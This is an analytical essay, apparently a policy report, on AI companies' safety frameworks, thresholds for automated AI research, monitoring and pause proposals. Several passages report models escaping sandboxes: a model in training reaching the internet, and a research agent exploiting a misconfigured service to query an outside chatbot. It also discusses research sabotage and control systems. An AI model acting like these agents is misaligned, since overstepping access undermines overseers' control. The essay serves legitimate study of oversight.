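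Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed revisions, although he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitments were fixed. He considered keeping the old commitment until the last possible moment, but decided against it because that moment might come fairly soon, and because dropping the commitment just as it became hard to keep would have set a worse example for other companies.

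Losing the promise to halt matters for timing because a dependable promise can make up for a late threshold. But Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old threshold was already weaker than it looked, and version 3 mainly revealed this. The critics would then have lost less than they think, and they would have been right to distrust the promise.

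Anthropic does seem to be meeting its new goals. By April 2, about five weeks after version 3 took effect, it had launched a planned set of ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed ones. Both steps were useful, but launching the projects is easier than finishing them, and neither step protects a model from theft.

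Choosing achievable goals can also leave the slowest work undone. Karnofsky now doubts that protecting weights is always the best use of a security team's time, because defending them against the strongest attackers is so hard. He worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. Prioritizing those improvements may be right for a company with limited staff, but it doesn't bring the company closer to security against state attackers.

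### Rivals without the same safeguards

The frameworks also let companies do less if their competitors do less. OpenAI's exception, announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, applies only if another developer "releases a high-risk system" without comparable safeguards.

METR's 2023 template for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested letting a company continue if it had "exhausted other avenues for preventing these risks" from rivals, provided it told its staff, its board and the state authorities that continuing was no longer safe. Under version 3, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations, so it can depart from them even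 without such an exception.

OpenAI's exception works poorly for AI research because it depends on a rival releasing something. A rival could automate its own research with a model that it never releases. OpenAI would face the same competitive pressure, but it couldn't use the exception and might not know the model existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Karnofsky makes the same point about models that competitors are still training or use only internally, and gives it as a reason not to tie Anthropic's conduct to theirs.

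Both companies conclude from this that developers should be cautious together. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful developers don't lose ground. Karnofsky goes further and thinks that one company pausing alone could do harm, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity, and it would probably help them raise money and hire people. He also thinks a proposal that everyone stop is more credible from a company leading the race than from one that has dropped out.

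He also doesn't expect a pause to persuade governments, because of what he calls the grey zone. A company may be unable to show that a risk is low long before it can convince anyone that the risk is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped training in such a situation might seem to be raising a false alarm.

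The grey zone is a serious problem for anyone who wants earlier thresholds, because these will usually trigger on weaker evidence of danger, making it harder to persuade competitors or politicians to make sacrifices. Karnofsky thinks a developer could be right to pause alone in some future circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone can define those circumstances well enough to commit to pausing in advance.

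His argument is strongest against long pauses. A two-year halt to build state-level security would last about three times as long as the estimated American lead over Chinese developers, so the company's model might no longer be worth stealing by the time it was secure.

The argument is weaker against safeguards that protect the company's own research. A company that stops a model from tampering with its successor benefits regardless of what its rivals do. The argument applies partly to security against theft, because protecting one model does less good if a spy can steal a similar one from a competitor.

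Competition also does little to excuse a failure to prepare for state-level security. The need to keep up is a reason for a company not to work under the strictest security before it has to, but the company can still get the buildings ready, since preparation needn't slow research. Preparation does cost money, and a rival might spend the same amount on more computing power, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

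### Pausing in practice

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of its policy. Within eight months, OpenAI had stopped several parts of its work.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra |
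| From August 7 | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical cyber level |
| Until August 28 | A large reinforcement learning run | OpenAI wanted stronger safeguards in place and more evidence of alignment first |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |

These pauses set back OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security rules and says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. The company also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Critics who assumed that developers would always give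 in to commercial pressure should give OpenAI some credit for this.

But a capability threshold played a clear part only in August, and it was the cyber threshold. OpenAI paused in September because something had already gone wrong. A pause after an incident can prevent the next one, but it does little about a theft, or about sabotage that nobody notices. The more worrying kinds of sabotage in AI research, such as subtly poor safety work, might never cause an incident.

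The pauses were also short, at eleven days and two weeks, which is about as long as it takes to change software and network settings. If OpenAI needed two years to secure a model against a state, it would have to stop for more than fifty times as long as either pause. The short pauses are little evidence of whether a company would accept one that long.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any security incident. Exame adds that the aim was to strengthen safety. A voluntary delay before training starts is much closer to what critics want than a halt after a break-in. The delay was also substantial, at about a fifth of the American lead over China.

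### How quickly did OpenAI react?

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest. Constantin reported that the model that escaped had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, which is an example of the detection lag.

There was also some warning in the July incident. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, reports that the internal software service behind the agents' message board became unstable and went down on July 4, and that OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, so OpenAI had nearly a week in which a broader pause might have prevented it.

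By September OpenAI was responding faster. A research agent doing a training task found a badly configured network service and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August it had written that, after a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

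OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This alone wouldn't have helped much in September, when nearly all the delay came before the order. OpenAI has therefore also made some stops automatic, for example when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

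These changes are probably OpenAI's best answer to the criticism that thresholds trigger too late, because monitoring every frontier model doesn't depend on a threshold being reached. Neither do the three stages of use that OpenAI described in November. A new model starts in isolation, because OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff can use it for ordinary work only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk.

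Tying safeguards to what a model can access, rather than to what the company thinks the model can do, removes much of the guesswork. This works less well for safeguards that take a long time to build. A company can refuse to move a model to the next stage until its monitors work, but it would be reluctant to keep a valuable model isolated for two years while builders finish a data centre.

### What has changed in OpenAI's framework?

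On August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current one. It wanted the new approach to cover training as well as release, and to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout. This concedes part of the criticism, because a framework that focuses on release does little about what a model can do to its developer.

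The promise came at an awkward time because of a Financial Times report, covered in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed such dangers. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI has since published more, including the Astra safeguards and the account of its three stages. It has also signed agreements with four outside assessors, among them METR. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will have access to unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR could then find problems while a model is still in training, when a pause would help most.

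California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The courts have not yet tested that claim.

As far as public announcements show, none of this has changed OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds, which still stand as it wrote them in April 2025.

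## What earlier triggers have been proposed, and what would they cost?

If a safeguard takes two years to build, something has to prompt the company to start at least two years before it needs the safeguard. Critics, researchers and company leaders have proposed lower capability thresholds, safety margins, deadlines, outside inspection, shared limits and mandatory waiting periods. These proposals differ in what they measure, who decides, how much warning they give, and how often they would burden a company needlessly.

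### A lower capability line

The critic who estimated that roughly three years' worth of progress could occur before OpenAI's Critical level was reached also proposed a replacement. Developers would halt once a model's 50% time horizon on METR's measure reached two months, as judged by an independent body. The critic chose two months because a good researcher working without AI takes about that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The critic admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, but cares more about fixing a concrete line in advance. The critic considers an immediate pause ideal, but thinks politicians would more easily accept a line that has not yet been reached.

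Two months of full-time work is about 333 hours. By spring 2026 the best models had reached a horizon of about 16 hours, the longest that METR thinks its current tasks can measure reliably. Reaching 333 hours would take about 4.4 more doublings. If horizons double every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, models would get there in about 13 months, in mid-2027. If horizons double every four months, it would take 17 to 18 months, until autumn 2027.

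The critic, writing in May 2026, hoped for roughly two years, but the critic's own doubling time of about three and a half months gives only 15 months. The difference comes from how one converts months into hours and where one starts, rather than from the assumed pace. Two months of clock time, including nights and weekends, is about 1,460 hours, and reaching that from 16 hours would take about 23 months. Starting from a horizon of three hours would also give about two years. METR counts working time, so it is probably better to plan around the shorter estimates.

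If a company had started work on a safeguard that takes two years on the day the critic wrote, it would reach the threshold after 13 to 18 months and then have to halt for 6 to 11 months to finish the safeguard. A company that started only at the threshold would have to halt for the full two years.

The two-month line isn't especially early, either. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own acceleration threshold, according to *Iron Makes Iron* in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI. The two-month line would therefore probably trigger after Anthropic's threshold but before OpenAI's lagging test.

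It would also be expensive to measure. If testers wanted three people to attempt each of 20 two-month tasks, they would have to pay for ten years of skilled work. The result might still mislead them, because a model can be good at well-specified tasks and poor at deciding which research is worth doing.

A commenter on Anthropic's 2025 policy proposed a much lower AI R&D-4 threshold, set at software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic had used that level only as an early marker in 2024. To the commenter, the ASL-3 safeguards seemed about right for that level, and the lower threshold would have let Anthropic practise applying its policy before it suddenly had an endless supply of automated workers. Models have since passed this level. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

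On the same trends, models can do two-hour tasks about 22 to 30 months before they can do two-month tasks, and eight-hour tasks about 16 to 22 months before. A threshold set at two-hour tasks would therefore have given a company roughly the two years it needs.

Whether a trigger at two-hour tasks would have been a false alarm depends on what it required. METR agreed in spring 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, which could do far longer tasks, still couldn't automate research, so a halt at two-hour tasks would have stopped development long before models became that capable. Requiring ASL-3 at that point would have added little burden for Anthropic, because it activated those protections in May 2025 for other reasons.

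### Margins and deadlines

A company can also keep a high threshold but act before reaching it. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which would have given about six months' warning at the growth rate Anthropic later estimated. For a safeguard that takes two years to put in place, the buffer would have to cover two years of that growth, a factor of about 1,200.

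Testers would then have to judge from one model what another with 1,200 times the effective compute could do. Anthropic found that it couldn't confidently make such predictions even for a sixfold increase. Tests measure what a model can do now, but a buffer requires knowing how quickly its abilities will grow with scale and how much more people will get out of it with better tools. A very large buffer would also cover nearly every new model, so the company would learn little about any particular one from a trigger.

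In the same policy, Anthropic included another margin that required no such prediction. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and likewise for each higher level, but later dropped this promise. Writing a test too early wastes only some staff time, so this was probably the least burdensome early trigger anyone has proposed. However, it covered only tests, so a company could have a good test for a danger without having started on the data centre that would protect against it.

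The deadline that Clymer and colleagues propose, the day AI agents automate most research, avoids detection lag because work on the safeguards starts now.

The company still has to guess when the deadline will arrive. In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues projected that agents might do week-long software tasks by early 2027. A working week is 40 hours, about 1.3 doublings above 16 hours, so on the trends above, models probably reached that level between summer and autumn 2026. A company that had planned around the projection would have had several months less than it expected.

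A deadline is also easy to ignore if nobody enforces it. When a model crosses a threshold, outsiders can ask whether the safeguards are ready, but a company falling behind on a deadline may have nothing to announce until the deadline arrives.

### Letting outsiders watch

Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They don't set a numerical trigger, and they acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely. They want companies to submit standard reports on automation and research budgets. Companies might also have to explain how they decide to use an AI research system more widely internally, where they let it influence important decisions, and how they supervise it.

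The paper's stronger options resemble the supervision of nuclear plants and banks, where government staff work on site. Independent evaluators could test a system before a company uses it internally, or work inside the company permanently. The paper suggests applying these rules to companies whose systems lead in AI research ability or exceed "some meaningful threshold" of it, which officials would have to set.

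When companies scale up automated research, governments could require reliable monitoring, wider consultation, or a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also require companies to run some systems on isolated networks, and could work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting everything down. The cap would address the critics' concern about acceleration most directly, but regulators would quickly need a measure of capability that they trusted.

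In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators who would have desks, badges and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information, but not findings it disliked. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks the companies haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

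*Iron Makes Iron* describes a METR study that gives some idea of what outside access can achieve. With extensive access to Anthropic, METR found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR published this soon afterwards, so the detection lag was short compared with earlier reviews.

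Outsiders couldn't fully check the result because Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version. Hyperdimensional also reports sceptics' objection that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If that explains most of the speed-up, a trigger based on pace alone would have given a false alarm about automated research. Anthropic's threshold has a condition meant to prevent this error.

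Rules can also take effect once a company reaches a certain size, so that nobody has to detect a dangerous ability first. Anthropic proposed this in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Its rules would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 basic computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator, and let outsiders test their models in four areas, including automated research. An agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

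Duties triggered by a company's size would begin on time, because a company knows its revenue and computing use. Some companies with harmless models would have to write reports, which is a fairly small burden. But size only determines who gets tested, and regulators would still have to decide what test result justified blocking a model.

### A shared limit measured by perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all leading developers would observe. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers then look at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

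log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithm of that probability)

Lower scores are better. The table shows OpenAI's figures and the abilities it associates with them. The middle column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
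|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading models' written reasoning, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30, proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.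 They also want the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models.

If developers set a limit of this kind at the right point and obey it, the safeguard will be ready in time, because they would have to finish it before going further. This would delay their work, and nobody knows how long they would have to wait at the first limit, because that depends on how long the research on monitoring takes.

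Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. A company can measure it once the main training run is over, before spending months adding other skills and tools. It also captures improvements whether people or AI produced them. This is useful because OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its scores in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring an avalanche of advances in training as soon as 2027, so a measure that companies can already use has some appeal.

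Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored only slightly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years by other means, especially by training models to reason step by step. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score might have allowed all of that progress. That is roughly as many years of progress as critics say could occur before OpenAI's Critical level is triggered.

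Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and, according to Mint's *Explained*, several others: developers use different test texts and training data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. As models approach that score, smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps between safety checks.

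OpenAI's figures come from testing its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that they haven't trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. InfoCom notes that third parties therefore can't check the results. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

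Microsoft has shown that a limited comparison between companies can work. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because the two companies also split text into tokens in the same way. But the test doesn't confirm OpenAI's own scores, since it was run on Microsoft's model. For wider comparisons, Microsoft suggests measuring the error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a company splits the text.

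Adopting a limit would also change developers' incentives. They now want low perplexity scores, but a company near the limit would benefit from reporting a higher score than its model deserved. It might choose harder test text, or stop training just short of the limit and improve the model by methods that perplexity doesn't capture. The other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity would have to detect these tactics.

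OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the company's leaders name no one to verify compliance and no penalty for breaking the limit. Their plan relies on agreement among developers and gives governments no specific role. Altman calls it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. No one can say how much warning the limit would give until developers agree on a number.

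### A waiting period set by law

Amodei's proposals for legislation would leave more of the decisions to the state than those in Altman and Brockman's essay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block their training, release or internal use. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

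He also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic is already trying a voluntary 14-day version.

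One can estimate the effect from OpenAI's example for its Critical level, in which a generation takes four weeks instead of about twenty. The estimate assumes that each generation needs the previous model's help and that capabilities work stops during the wait.

| Wait after each model | Time per generation | Pace compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 days | 5 times |
| 14 days | 42 days | 3.3 times |
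| 60 days | 88 days | 1.6 times |
| 90 days | 118 days | 1.2 times |

The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could continue the research in the meantime. But a compulsory wait would set a minimum time before each new model could contribute to its successor. Ord showed that progress can't become infinite in a finite time if every step takes some minimum time.

A wait of this length would also give outside reviewers time to work. METR took 29 days to review Anthropic's sabotage report and 52 days to review its claims about automated research, so both reviews would have fitted into a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one. People could learn something about a model before it helped to build another, without first agreeing that it had crossed an AI R&D threshold, though they would still have to agree on what makes a model "much more capable".

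The 90-day waiting period is too short to finish a secure data centre, so it does little for the safeguards that take longest to build. Amodei's last principle could do more. An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't say what the thresholds should be, so the agency would have to settle the dispute over where to set them. Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but Anthropic prefers tests of capability, and Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a concrete alternative.

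Mowshowitz supports several of these measures but doubts that they would have much force. He doesn't know how to write rules for risk reports that would stop a reluctant company from complying on paper while avoiding their purpose. Others want the law to go much further. Representative Greg Casar says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

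### What would a needless trigger cost?

Nobody appears to have measured how often any of these triggers would fire without good reason, so the table's last column is a rough judgement.

| Proposal | What it measures | Who decides | Warning | Risk of firing needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month time horizon | Length of tasks | Independent body | 13 to 18 months from spring 2026 | Moderate, because research is messier than the tasks |
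| Two-to-eight-hour tasks | Length of tasks | Developer | 16 to 30 months before the two-month line | High for a halt, low for basic security |
| Sixfold buffer | Predicted distance to a threshold | Developer | About six months | Moderate, because the prediction is unreliable |
| Deadline | Forecast date of automation | Developer | Two years or more, if the forecast holds | Low, unless automation never comes |
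| Reports and evaluators | Automation, pace and incidents | Auditors and governments | Continuous | Low, though the running costs are constant |
| Perplexity limit | Prediction of text | Developers jointly | Unknown until they set a limit | Unknown |
| Waiting period | Jump in capability | Law and an agency | 60 to 90 days per model | High, because most models may prove safe to use |

The harm from a false alarm depends mainly on what a company has to do in response. Suppose that a danger would cause a loss of 100 units, and that either a safeguard or a long halt would prevent it entirely. If the safeguard means losing one unit, it is worthwhile when the chance of the danger is above 1%. If the halt means losing 50 units, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%. Developers can therefore justify keeping records, writing tests and designing secure buildings on weak evidence, but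 they need much stronger evidence to justify stopping training.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly want the United States to take steps now that would have minimal downside if the risks prove overblown. The government would prepare the means to slow automated research without yet using them. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

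Slowing down would delay the benefits of AI, even if nothing goes wrong. Fist and Khan mention cures for diseases and robotic labour, and Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring some medical advances forward by years or decades. If a needless halt delays a cure by a year, patients will die whom the cure would have saved. Hyperdimensional acknowledges that people must keep practical control over AI development, but warns that rules against runaway self-improvement could also restrict the ordinary use of AI to improve AI, which would harm medicine, economic growth and national security.

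Amodei sees the same trade-off and favours some delay. In September he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has postponed its next training run by six weeks, a much shorter delay.

False alarms could also make people less willing to believe the next warning. Holden Karnofsky's grey zone makes this likely, because a company may go many months without being able to rule out a danger or find good evidence that it is real. A company that halted at two-hour tasks would have had to defend the decision for more than a year while its competitors released better models and nothing terrible happened. Its leaders would be tempted to raise the threshold, and critics could fairly say that they had done so for convenience.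 There is little direct evidence about how much trust a false alarm would destroy, but the risk is much smaller if the early trigger only starts preparations.

Delays give an advantage to developers that don't take part. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei's estimate in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Two 90-day waits could use up six months of the lead over Chinese models if each delayed development by the full 90 days. An American law would bind all American competitors but not Chinese ones, which is partly why Amodei also wants export controls on chips and negotiations with other governments.

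American competition law also restricts voluntary agreements between rival companies. Infobae reports that Amodei's plan for common limits would need an antitrust exemption. A government with the power to slow research could also misuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that officials might hold back every company except a favoured one, and Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators.
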